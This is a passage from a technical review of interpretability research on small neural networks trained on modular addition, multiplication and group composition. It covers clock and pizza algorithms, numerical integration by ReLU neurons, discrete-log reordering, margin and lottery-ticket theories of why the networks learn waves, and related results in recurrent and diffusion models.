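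For the ρ-set account, the program first builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. In this network, every pair of inputs produces the same set of logits, assigned to different answers. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs, so the program only needs to compute the margin for one. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is bigger than this difference, the real network must be right.

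Researchers tested three ways of checking accuracy on 100 networks trained on S5. Trying every pair of elements took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. A program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, because the coset account leaves so much unspecified that the possible error was always larger than the correct answer's lead over the alternatives.

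These guarantees are useful as a test of the explanation. Nobody needs them to measure the networks' accuracy, since trying every pair takes about two seconds. A good guarantee holds for every input and shows that the explanation covers everything that affects the answers, including the sizes of the weights. Ablation and similar experiments show only that the network behaved as expected under the particular changes tried.

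A poor guarantee is harder to interpret, because someone has to translate a verbal explanation into a program, and a clumsy or overcautious translation gives a low figure even if the explanation is largely right. Wu and colleagues accept that this may apply to their coset program. They also used their method to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, but the resulting bound was not meaningful.

Wu and colleagues found that the circuit did not match their formula in 45 of the 100 networks. In some of these, the arrow varied between neurons, and those networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams reported, so checking neurons one at a time would not have revealed the mismatch. The guarantee averaged 91.7% across the 55 networks that matched the formula.

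### Beyond rearrangements

The ρ-set account works best for groups with small ρ-sets. It did not fit 45% of networks for S5, 48% for S4 (the rearrangements of four objects) and 78% for A5. In a cyclic group with a prime modulus, the smallest useful ρ-set contains every number. A full circuit for the modulus 113 would therefore need 113² = 12,769 neurons, one for every entry in the addition table, and would offer no advantage over memorising the table. Wu and colleagues note that networks for modular addition instead use a sum over single neurons, which needs fewer neurons but produces the weak signal for nearly opposite numbers that is typical of the pizza algorithm.

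Dihedral groups probably pose the same problem. Each reflection generates a subgroup of two elements, so the smallest useful ρ-set for a 59-sided polygon is its 59 corners. A full circuit would need 3,481 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues showed that networks trained on these groups use representations, but not how the neurons combine them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved for every finite group, using an approximation that holds while the logits are small, that training on the full table almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation. The neuron's weights then depend on the matrix only through two arrows, one on each side, which is the form Wu and colleagues had found in their ReLU networks. The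 theorem supports the role of representations but not that of cosets, because it does not require the arrows to belong to a ρ-set.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, asked what else such networks learn about a group. They trained networks on cyclic, symmetric and dihedral groups, then trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal values. For some subgroups, a classifier could reliably detect when both inputs belonged to the subgroup, although the training data did not identify any subgroups. This is weaker evidence for cosets than it may seem, because in networks that receive the two inputs side by side, a classifier could do the same from the raw input by learning which symbols are in the subgroup.

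Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treat the identity as special. Accuracy on products with the identity rose in step with accuracy on all other products. When they left an element out of training altogether, no network could reliably multiply it by the identity, although the answer is the element itself. A person who knows what an identity is could do this for a symbol they had never seen. These networks store separate weights for each symbol, so they never learn useful weights for one that is left out of training.

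## Which parts stayed unexplained, and for how long?

The first papers on these networks left several things unexplained. Nanda and colleagues showed which waves come out of an addition network's neurons, but not how the neurons make them. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. Most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained failed a test for circular embeddings, and their 2023 paper left those networks for future work. Later researchers explained some of these results within two or three years, but others are still only partly explained.

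### How neurons double an angle

In the pizza algorithm, the neurons receive a point at half the angle of the sum and must produce a point at the full angle. Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of 44 neurons that do this together in one small network, but the list doesn't show why the computation works.

The same question was open for Nanda and colleagues' network. The undated notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* work through their paper and stop at this step.

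An answer for pizza networks came at the end of 2024, when Yip, Agrawal and colleagues argued in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. You can estimate an integral by slicing the area into thin upright rectangles and adding up their areas, and in this account each neuron supplies one rectangle.

Take a neuron whose waves in a and b both peak at the angle φ, which is its phase. Its pre-activation is

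cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)

The first factor is the same for every neuron with this frequency. The second depends on the neuron's phase and is largest when φ equals w(a + b)/2, the half-angle of the sum. If the first factor is positive, the ReLU outputs zero for every neuron whose phase is more than 90 degrees from the half-angle. If it is negative, only those neurons are active.

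Yip and colleagues found that a neuron with phase φ sends its output in the direction 2φ. Phases 180 degrees apart give the same direction when doubled, so it doesn't matter which half of the circle is active. The active neurons' phases cover half a circle, so their output directions cover a full circle. The strongest output points in the direction w(a + b), which is twice the half-angle w(a + b)/2.

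The exact result comes from adding up the outputs of evenly spaced neurons, each multiplied by cos(2φ). As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral over φ, once round the circle:

∫ ReLU(2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b))

A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. As φ goes round the circle, the input completes one cycle and cos(2φ) completes two, so their product averages to zero. The absolute value of a cosine is the sum of a constant of about 0.64, a two-cycle wave of height 4/(3π), or about 0.42, and smaller waves with four, six and more cycles. When this sum is multiplied by cos(2φ) and averaged, every part except the two-cycle wave averages to zero, which leaves a term in cos(w(a + b)). Multiplying by sin(2φ) instead gives the matching sine term. Output weights of cos(wc − 2φ) for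 each answer c therefore produce the pizza formula for the logits.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the half-angle is 231.4 degrees, and eight neurons are enough to get close.

| Phase φ | Input | Output | Direction 2φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.12 | 0 | 0° |
| 45° | −1.79 | 0 | 90° |
| 90° | −1.41 | 0 | 180° |
| 135° | −0.20 | 0 | 270° |
| 180° | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0° |
| 225° | 1.79 | 1.79 | 90° |
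| 270° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.20 | 0.20 | 270° |

The outputs at 0 and 180 degrees partly cancel, leaving −0.29 horizontally, and those at 90 and 270 degrees leave 1.59 vertically. The combined arrow points at 100.2 degrees, close to the 102.9 degrees for the right answer, 2. These eight neurons implement the recipe with four absolute values that Zhong and colleagues had proposed, so that recipe roughly approximates the integral. Twelve neurons, one every 30 degrees, would give 103.6 degrees.

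### How good is the approximation?

Yip and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention, 512 neurons and a modulus of 59. The trained model used four key frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. For most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% in the output weights. At frequency 12, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

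The phases were less evenly spaced than in the theory's ideal case. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged about 3.1 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2.8 degrees. If the phases were scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would about equal their average, so the spacing was only slightly more even than chance. With this many neurons, the spacing doesn't need to be very even.

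The researchers then compared the neurons' weighted sum with the exact integral. They also wanted to prove a limit on the error without running the network on every pair of numbers, much as Wu and colleagues did for accuracy in group networks. The proof uses the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2, so its height can't change much across a thin rectangle. The table gives the measured error and the proven limit as shares of the integral's average size.

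| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved limit on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

An error limit below 100% is better than assuming that the neurons output nothing, so the interpretation constrains what the neurons can do. But the limit is still too loose by a factor of about ten or more. Where phases crowd together next to a gap, the errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to include this cancellation in a fast proof. The limit also applies to one frequency at a time and leaves out some small terms, so it isn't yet a guarantee about the whole network's answers.

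To check that the result was not peculiar to one network, they trained 151 networks from different random starts. They ran the remaining checks only on the 100 in which every neuron's strongest input frequency was also its strongest output frequency. In 78 of these, the output phases closely followed the doubled input phases at all key frequencies, and in 54 the phases were spaced evenly enough to meet their loose standard. The measured errors were all below 10% in 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. They conclude that numerical integration occurs in most trained networks. This seems right for the 100 networks they selected, and probably for another 27 in which fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies, but the evidence doesn't cover the other 24.

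### A pizza network with the scores of a clock

One result seemed to contradict the whole account. Yip and colleagues built their main network with constant attention, so it should have followed the pizza formula, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance of its logits and the pizza formula only 86%.

The reason is a second, weaker wave in the neurons. In about 84% of neurons across the networks, the second-largest component had twice the neuron's main frequency. Its phase was twice the main phase plus half a turn. This second wave is the accompanying pizza that Zhong and colleagues had seen in the embedding. Yip and colleagues found that the same neurons carry both waves.

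The second wave reaches the logits through the half of the ReLU's output that is proportional to its input. That half cancels for the main wave, but the second wave has two cycles per turn, like the output weights, so it survives. It adds a multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score of answer c. This is the accompanying pizza's formula, which raises the right answer's score for the nearly opposite numbers that the main wave handles badly.

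The sizes of the waves in an absolute cosine also explain why the total looks like a clock. The main wave's factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is roughly 0.64 + 0.42 cos(w(a − b)). If the second wave is strong enough to cancel the cosine term, the remaining factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair, while the pizza's factor ranges from 0 to 1. A nearly constant factor gives the clock formula. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half of the ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

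In the finished Model A, by contrast, the accompanying pizzas hardly mattered. The training settings may explain the difference. Model A trained for 20,000 passes with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes with a weight decay of 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the accompanying pizzas, as Zhong and colleagues conjectured, much weaker weight decay would leave them in place. Neither paper varies the weight decay to test this.

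Yip and colleagues studied only networks with constant attention. Their derivation applies when a neuron receives a plain sum of two waves with equal phases, so it doesn't cover the few neurons in networks with ordinary attention that also receive a wave in a + b. The explanation of the 2022 network, which had ordinary attention, is therefore still incomplete.

### Multiplication with the numbers in another order

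Researchers could not see any pattern to explain in networks trained on modular multiplication. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) applied the Fourier transform to these networks. Addition networks use a few frequencies, but the multiplication networks used all of them about equally, with cosine components stronger than sine components. The researchers didn't attempt a formula for what the networks compute.

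They also moved parts of trained networks to new tasks. A transformer that had learned one of the two operations helped with learning the other, but the embeddings did not carry over.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Huu Danh Nguyen of Stanford University argues that the lack of pattern came from the order in which researchers listed the numbers. With a prime modulus, you can write every non-zero number as a power of one well-chosen base. For modulus 7 and base 3, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5.

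| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply two numbers modulo 7, you write each as a power of 3 and add the exponents. For 2 × 6, the exponents are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7, the same as the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If the sum is 6 or more, you subtract 6, because 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7. For 6 × 4, the exponents 3 and 4 add up to 7, which becomes 1, so the answer is 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Mathematicians call the exponent the discrete logarithm of the number.

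The clock algorithm works here if the numbers are arranged around the dial in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. At frequency 1, the number 2 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 300 degrees, which is the position of 5. The score for 5 is 1. Its neighbours on this dial, 4 and 1, score 0.5, then 6 and 3 score −0.5, and 2 scores −1.

A network that multiplies with a discrete-log clock will show waves at every frequency when analysed with the numbers in their usual order. By a standard result in number theory, a cosine and sine in the exponent spread equally over all the non-constant frequencies when rewritten as waves in the number itself. A discrete-log clock would therefore produce the equal use of frequencies that Furuta and colleagues reported. The idea also fits their transfer results, because addition and multiplication need the same operations on a clock but place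 the numbers differently, and the embedding sets those places.

Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 113, using the same design and settings as Nanda and colleagues. He left out zero because, unlike the other numbers, it is not a power of 3 modulo 113. The network fitted its training pairs by about pass 500 and began to get the other pairs right between passes 9,000 and 14,000. He then analysed its weights with the numbers in their usual order and again with them ordered by their exponents as powers of 3.

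| Measure | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | None | 4 |
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if one frequency has nearly all the strength. The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Nguyen plotted neurons' outputs with both inputs ordered by exponent and saw diagonal stripes, as he would if the outputs depended on the sum of the exponents. He reports the same pattern for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each, and for about 80% of random starts with modulus 113.

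This is good evidence that the embedding follows the exponents, because the usual order of the numbers could not by accident produce so few frequencies in the order of their exponents. The waves in the additive comparison repeat every 112 numbers, although addition modulo 113 repeats every 113. This small flaw is unlikely to matter, since Furuta and colleagues had already found a flat spectrum.

The evidence for the second half of the name is weaker. A pizza network also starts from circles and has neurons tuned to one frequency, so these results don't show whether the network uses a clock or a pizza on the reordered dial. Nguyen also reports no ablation and no fit of the clock formula to the logits, the tests that supported the addition result. In the order of exponents, a number c and its negative, 113 − c, sit 56 places apart. Of the network's four waves, those of frequency 2, 8 and 56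 have the same value at both, so only the wave of frequency 47 differs between them. A simple ablation would be to delete that wave, which should leave the network unable to choose between the right answer and its negative if the account is right. The paper also doesn't explain why roughly 20% of random starts did not show the pattern.

The idea of relabelling predates 2026. It rests on an equivalence that Power and colleagues pointed out in 2022, and the theory of Chughtai and colleagues already covered this group. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues found the discrete logarithm in 2024 in weights they had derived mathematically for simpler networks. More than two years passed between the report of a dense spectrum and a paper that reordered the numbers of a trained transformer, although researchers had described the mathematics for the reordering before that report.

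Nguyen also has a network that raises one number to the power of another modulo 41 with perfect accuracy. He calls the results preliminary and has not yet worked out how the network does this.

### Networks that failed the circle test

Zhong and colleagues defined a score called circularity to pick out networks with circular embeddings automatically. They took the four directions along which a network's embeddings vary most (the first four principal components), found the single wave that best fitted each one, and averaged the fractions of variance that these waves explained. They counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. Models A and B scored about 99.8%.

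The limit is strict enough that if three of the directions are perfect waves, the fourth has to be at least 98% wave for the network to pass. The table shows how many of the transformers with perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs passed.

| Layers | Networks that passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Among the networks that failed, Zhong and colleagues showed one whose main direction arranged the numbers along a line, after reordering, and another whose first three directions formed a looping curve. They left the analysis of these networks to others. In their abstract they refer to "even more complex procedures", but their pictures show only embeddings, which are not enough to show that a network computes its answers in a strange way.

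McCracken and colleagues claimed in 2025 to have answered all the open questions about non-circular embeddings by tracing the looping curves to pairs of waves with different frequencies. If that is where the loops come from, no new algorithm is needed to explain them.

This explains the loops but not the percentages. The circularity score measures each direction separately, so four perfect waves would score 100% even if all their frequencies were different. A network fails only if at least one direction is not close to a single wave, and a frequency mismatch between two good waves can't cause that. The explanation also doesn't obviously cover the line, which is a single direction.

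Blending could explain many of the failures. If a network has two circles of nearly the same size, the directions of greatest variation are almost arbitrary, and principal component analysis may return mixtures of the two. A direction that is half one wave and half another would score 50%, even if both circles are perfect. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) gives this some support, because it finds circles in embeddings with the Fourier transform, which shows them better than principal components do. Blending is still a conjecture about the 2023 networks, and testing it would require recounting all of them with a Fourier-based measure.

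There is indirect evidence that many of the excluded networks use ordinary waves. McCracken and colleagues ran their neuron-replacement tests without first selecting networks for circular embeddings, and accuracy often stayed perfect. But they used far weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues, so their networks may not be representative of the 2023 ones. These results also do not explain why the share of circular networks drops so sharply when a transformer has a second layer.

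Other networks may have embeddings that really are not circles. In *Clustering and Alignment*, trained embeddings formed either circles or grids, with numbers at regular steps. Networks with circles were consistently more accurate on unseen sums, and those with imperfect grids did worse than those with clean ones. Zhong and colleagues kept only networks with perfect accuracy, so these grids may be a different phenomenon from the lines and loops they found.

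Researchers still describe circles as the normal outcome. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the two-dimensional circle "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. One of the studies it cites for this is by Zhong and colleagues, but about two thirds of the one-layer transformers and around nine in ten of the deeper ones in that study failed the circle test.

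## Why does training arrive at these methods?

Examining a network's internals shows which method it learned, but not why training led to that method when others would also give the right answers. Several theoretical papers and one experiment suggest that the waves that surprised Nanda in 2022 are close to the best solution available to a network of this kind under the usual training pressures.

### Adding without an order

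To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, a person gets 9, notices that it is too large and subtracts 7. Each step relies on knowing the order of the numbers. The network starts with seven unrelated symbols, and the addition table doesn't show which order people use. If you multiply every number in the table by 3 modulo 7, each entry becomes another correct entry. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6. The orders 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 therefore fit the table equally well.

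A network could still pick one order and place the numbers along a line. The sum of two positions would then run from 0 to 12, and every answer except 6 would need a high score at two sums seven places apart. The answer 2, for example, would need a high score at 2 and 9 but a low score in between. A ReLU neuron's output bends only once as its input grows, so the network would need several neurons to build the two peaks. A wave that repeats every seven places already peaks at both sums, so the network needs no extra step for the wrap-around.

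### Weights without training

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, January 2023) gives a formula for weights that let a network add modulo p without training. The network takes the two numbers side by side and has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each neuron uses one frequency, w. Its input weights are cos(wa + φ) for the first number, a, and cos(wb + ψ) for the second, b, and its output weight for answer c is cos(wc + χ). The phases φ and ψ are random, and χ must equal φ + ψ.

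Squaring supplies the multiplication that the clock method needs. The square of cos A + cos B contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Here A + B is w(a + b) + φ + ψ. Multiplying its cosine by the output weight gives, among other terms,

½ cos(w(a + b − c))

The phases cancel in this term, so it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other terms keep a phase that varies between neurons, so they mostly cancel when the network sums over its neurons. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles the useful term relative to what remains of the others. Gromov describes this as waves that interfere constructively at the right answer and destructively elsewhere.

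He then trained networks of the same design, and in those that generalised, φ + ψ − χ clustered around zero, as in the formula. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training adjusts the phases to cancel better than random ones do. The formula also covers tasks such as a² + b² modulo p, but Gromov could not find one for multiplication, although his networks learned it. For a³ + ab² + b, the networks never got more than 1% of the unseen answers right, even after training on 90% of the table. He wrote that it was unclear how to predict which functions a network would learn.

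The formula shows that a network can add with waves, but other sets of weights also give the right answers. Gromov's networks learned waves even without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so that penalty can't be the only reason training produces them.

### The widest margin

A wide enough network could memorise the table. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this with two squaring neurons for each pair of inputs. Together, the two neurons output 1 for the correct answer when given that pair, and 0 when given any other pair. This takes 2p² neurons and would work just as well if the answers in the table were random.

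They argue that training avoids such solutions because their margin is too small. The margin is the smallest gap, across all input pairs, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score. Doubling every weight in a squaring network multiplies all its scores by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that, if the loss includes a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the network with the lowest loss has nearly the widest margin possible for weights of that overall size.

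The theorem of Morwani and colleagues makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, and p is a prime greater than 2.
- It trains on the entire table.
- The penalty adds up the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight lists, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squared weights.

Under these assumptions, every neuron in a network with the widest margin uses a single frequency, and its phases satisfy Gromov's condition. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears in at least one neuron.

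The proof first replaces the margin with an average that is easier to handle. For each pair, it subtracts the average score of the wrong answers from the score of the right answer, then averages the results over all pairs. This average is never smaller than the true margin, which uses the worst pair and the highest-scoring wrong answer. It is also a sum over neurons, so each neuron can be optimised separately.

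A neuron contributes most to the average when it uses a single frequency. Its contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's two lists of input weights and its list of output weights. If all three lists have strength 1 at one frequency, the contribution is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the neuron divides the same total size equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the total is only 0.71.

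Finally, the proof combines such neurons so that every pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The average then equals the true margin, so no other network can do better. In the modulo 7 example, the six wrong answers also tied once all three frequencies were used.

The widest margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)). For p = 71, this is about six times the margin of the memorising network, even when that network's weights are rebalanced to increase its margin. Morwani and colleagues trained squaring networks with 500 neurons at this modulus, and their margins approached the predicted value. Almost every neuron ended up with one frequency. They also trained ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a typical neuron of these networks, the strongest frequency carried about 90% of the power.

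The theorem fits transformers less well. For a modulus of 113 it requires all 56 frequencies, but Nanda and colleagues' main network used five. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks without a trainable embedding, which are closest to the theorem's assumptions, do use nearly every frequency. Gromov's networks also fall outside the theorem, because he trained them with a squared-error loss.

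Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for groups, in which each neuron uses a single group representation and every non-trivial representation appears. The theorem requires a technical condition that holds for the groups of rearrangements of up to five objects. For five objects (the group S5), it also requires at least 1,190 neurons. The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined had 128 neurons and used two of the seven representations, so the theorem again matches the kind of structure but not the number of representations.

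### A lottery among frequencies

The margin theorem identifies the best solution but not how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the one on groups, follows individual neurons from their random starting weights. Its main network adds numbers modulo 23 using 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so it has one input phase φ and one output phase ψ at each frequency.

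Random weights contain a little of all 11 frequencies. For each one, let α be its strength in the neuron's input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be 2φ − ψ, the angle by which the output phase misses twice the input phase. Yip and colleagues had found that this angle is almost zero in a trained network. For squaring neurons with small weights, the three quantities change at approximately these rates:

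α: 2pαβ cos D

β: pα² cos D

D: −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

While the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, so the neurons and frequencies hardly affect one another. If α and β are equal at the start, the misalignment D moves towards zero. A frequency that starts twice as strong also has twice the relative growth rate. One with D at 60 degrees grows half as fast at first as one with D at zero. Alignment and growth speed each other up, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism and prove that if all frequencies start with the same strength, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably takes over the neuron.

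As He and colleagues show, lowering the loss while the weights are small amounts to increasing the right answer's average lead, the quantity Morwani and colleagues use in their proof of the margin argument.

The lottery also explains why the neurons spread out without any coordination between them. Each neuron starts with different random weights, so different frequencies win in different neurons. Alignment ties each neuron's output phase to its input phase but leaves the input phases scattered around the circle.

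The network needs neurons with different phases because a single neuron's output mixes the useful wave, in a + b − c, with two waves that depend on the neuron's phase. Those two waves cancel across neurons when the phases are evenly spaced. Adding up every frequency then produces a tall peak at the right answer and two false peaks at 2a and 2b, which rise half as far above the remaining answers. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 scores 2.5, the false peaks at 3 and 1 score 0.75, and the other four answers score −1. The false peaks appear because each neuron has the same phase for both numbers. Gromov's solution cancels them by using a separate phase for each number.

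To measure the benefit, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 squaring neurons and weights of a fixed size, and varied the number of frequencies.

| Frequencies used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

When they kept all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82. Guessing would give 3.14.

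Neurons that square their input make the equations tractable, but He and colleagues found that they often train unstably, with a few neurons dominating the output. ReLU neurons train more reliably and mostly keep to one frequency, with some leakage into its multiples. Training pushes them towards the third multiple about a ninth as strongly as towards the main frequency.

In another experiment, a ReLU network trained on 75% of the table with weight decay was already developing waves, mixed with other frequencies, while it memorised the training pairs. Weight decay then removed most of the extra frequencies, and accuracy on the unseen pairs rose.

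### Changing the learning rule

All these accounts assume that training follows the gradient of the loss. Sager and colleagues kept the task and network the same and tested how much the solution depends on the learning rule, which is how a network computes an error signal for each weight and uses it to change that weight. Their standard rule combined backpropagation, which computes the gradient, with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

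The effective number of neurons measures how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer carry the computation. It is the square of the sum of the sizes of the neurons' output weights, divided by the sum of the squares of those sizes. If 100 neurons have output weights of equal size and the rest have output weights of zero, the effective number is 100. The standard rule gave 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

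Sager and colleagues then rescaled the error signals so that they had the same length for every neuron in the layer but kept their directions. This spread the computation over almost the whole layer.

| | Standard rule | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Accuracy on unseen sums | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Smallest neurons removable before accuracy drops below 90% | 62% | 20% |
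| Training passes to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |

A new network needed 1,410 passes to learn subtraction, so the spread-out network had no head start. Most of the standard network's advantage came from its unused neurons, which it could use for the new task.

Weight decay concentrates these networks by shrinking any neuron whose error signal is too weak to offset it. When Sager and colleagues adjusted only the strength of the decay for each neuron, they got the same spread as with equal signals. Of the eight other optimisers they tried, only Nero did not produce concentrated networks. Nero normalises the signal separately for each neuron and uses no weight decay.

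Every rule that generalised on this task led to waves and to clock-like rather than pizza-like scores. The networks differed in how many frequencies they relied on. Keeping only the six strongest of the 15 input frequencies left accuracy at 86% under the standard rule but 69% with equal signals. Keeping six random frequencies gave 40% and 43%, respectively.

Networks trained with four of the learning rules fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. One of these rules, feedback alignment, sends the error backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. The learning rule affected whether a network generalised and how many neurons it used, but not which family of method it found. This holds for one network design. Among transformers, the strength of attention also matters.

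### Predictions and hindsight

Most of the theory came after the discoveries. Gromov cites the August 2022 post on Fourier multiplication, and Morwani and colleagues set out to explain what Nanda, Chughtai and their colleagues had observed. Knowing which methods networks learn made it easier to choose assumptions. Morwani and colleagues use the cubic penalty because it lets them combine neurons freely in the proof, but there would have been little reason to choose it before anyone had seen the waves.

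Even so, the argument depends only on the task, the type of neuron and a pressure towards wide margins. Someone could have worked it out before 2022 and predicted that each neuron would use one frequency, but they would have been wrong about how many frequencies a transformer uses.

The pizza algorithm could also have been predicted from the network's design, because constant attention can only add the embeddings. Nobody predicted it before Zhong and colleagues found it. They did make a successful prediction about wide transformers, but they based it on a trend in their experiments.

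For other groups, the idea was closer to a prediction, because Benton and Marks suggested representation theory at the start of Chughtai and colleagues' project. But Stander and colleagues discovered the near-constant values on cosets only when they examined trained networks.

Formulas for new tasks offer a fairer test of the theory. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends Gromov's weights to sums of several numbers and compares them with those of a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11, which learned similar periodic weights. The paper presents the formula first, but the researchers may have seen the trained weights before deriving it.

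People can easily miss a prediction. For example, Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication is relabelled addition, but a year later Gromov still had no formula for multiplication.

If He and colleagues are right, a network's starting weights largely determine its frequencies, which once looked arbitrary. A researcher could then predict each neuron's frequency before training and check it afterwards. Their equations are most reliable for small starting weights and training on the full table, so this test would be harder in the transformers where people first found the waves.

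## Do the same methods appear in larger and different networks?

Most of the networks described so far were small transformers or plain stacks of neurons, and each learned a single table. The waves inside them could be specific to that setting. To find out, some researchers trained other kinds of small network on modular addition, and others looked inside language models, which learn ordinary arithmetic from text along with many other things.

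### Reading one number at a time

A recurrent network reads its input in order and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each symbol. It has no attention, so it can't look back at the first number when it reaches the second. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained such a network, with a state of 256 numbers, on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. Its test loss fell to about zero after 4,000 passes.

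The network used the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) in its embedding, state and output weights. Only twelve directions in the output weights mattered, two for each frequency. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three lowered it to 87.3%, removing four to 28.3%, and removing all six to 0.9%, which is no better than guessing. In further runs with up to 70% of the table, the networks used six to eight frequencies.

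Rangamani also fitted waves in a + b to the final state along those directions, with relative errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. A pure pizza pattern would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained, so the fits suggest clock-like scores. Rangamani calls the result a complete description of how the network adds, but the fits don't show how it turns separate waves in a and b into a wave in a + b.

### Drawing the answer

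A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a one-layer diffusion transformer on addition modulo 23. The handwritten letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of F (5) and E (4), the network had to turn a square of noise into a J (9). A separate image classifier then identified the letter.

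With one fixed picture for each letter, the network grokked and used frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Kim and colleagues found that products of a wave in a and a wave in b dominated the input to its neurons, while waves in a alone or b alone had largely disappeared. For cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 1, the two products had coefficients of 138,910 and −139,849, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the angle-addition identity requires. The identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance across the four frequencies.

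The neurons in the diffusion model receive products of waves, and attention is the only earlier step that could have made them, so this is the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it. It is a counter-example to the conclusion of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the clock does not occur in practice, which they based on neurons that mostly receive a plain sum of waves. Because the model has an unusual design and a small modulus, the result is little evidence of how common the clock is.

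When Kim and colleagues then used 256 different pictures for each letter, the same design no longer generalised, even when they widened it. After they added a layer of neurons before the attention, accuracy on unseen sums reached 94%. The new layer sorted the pictures by letter.

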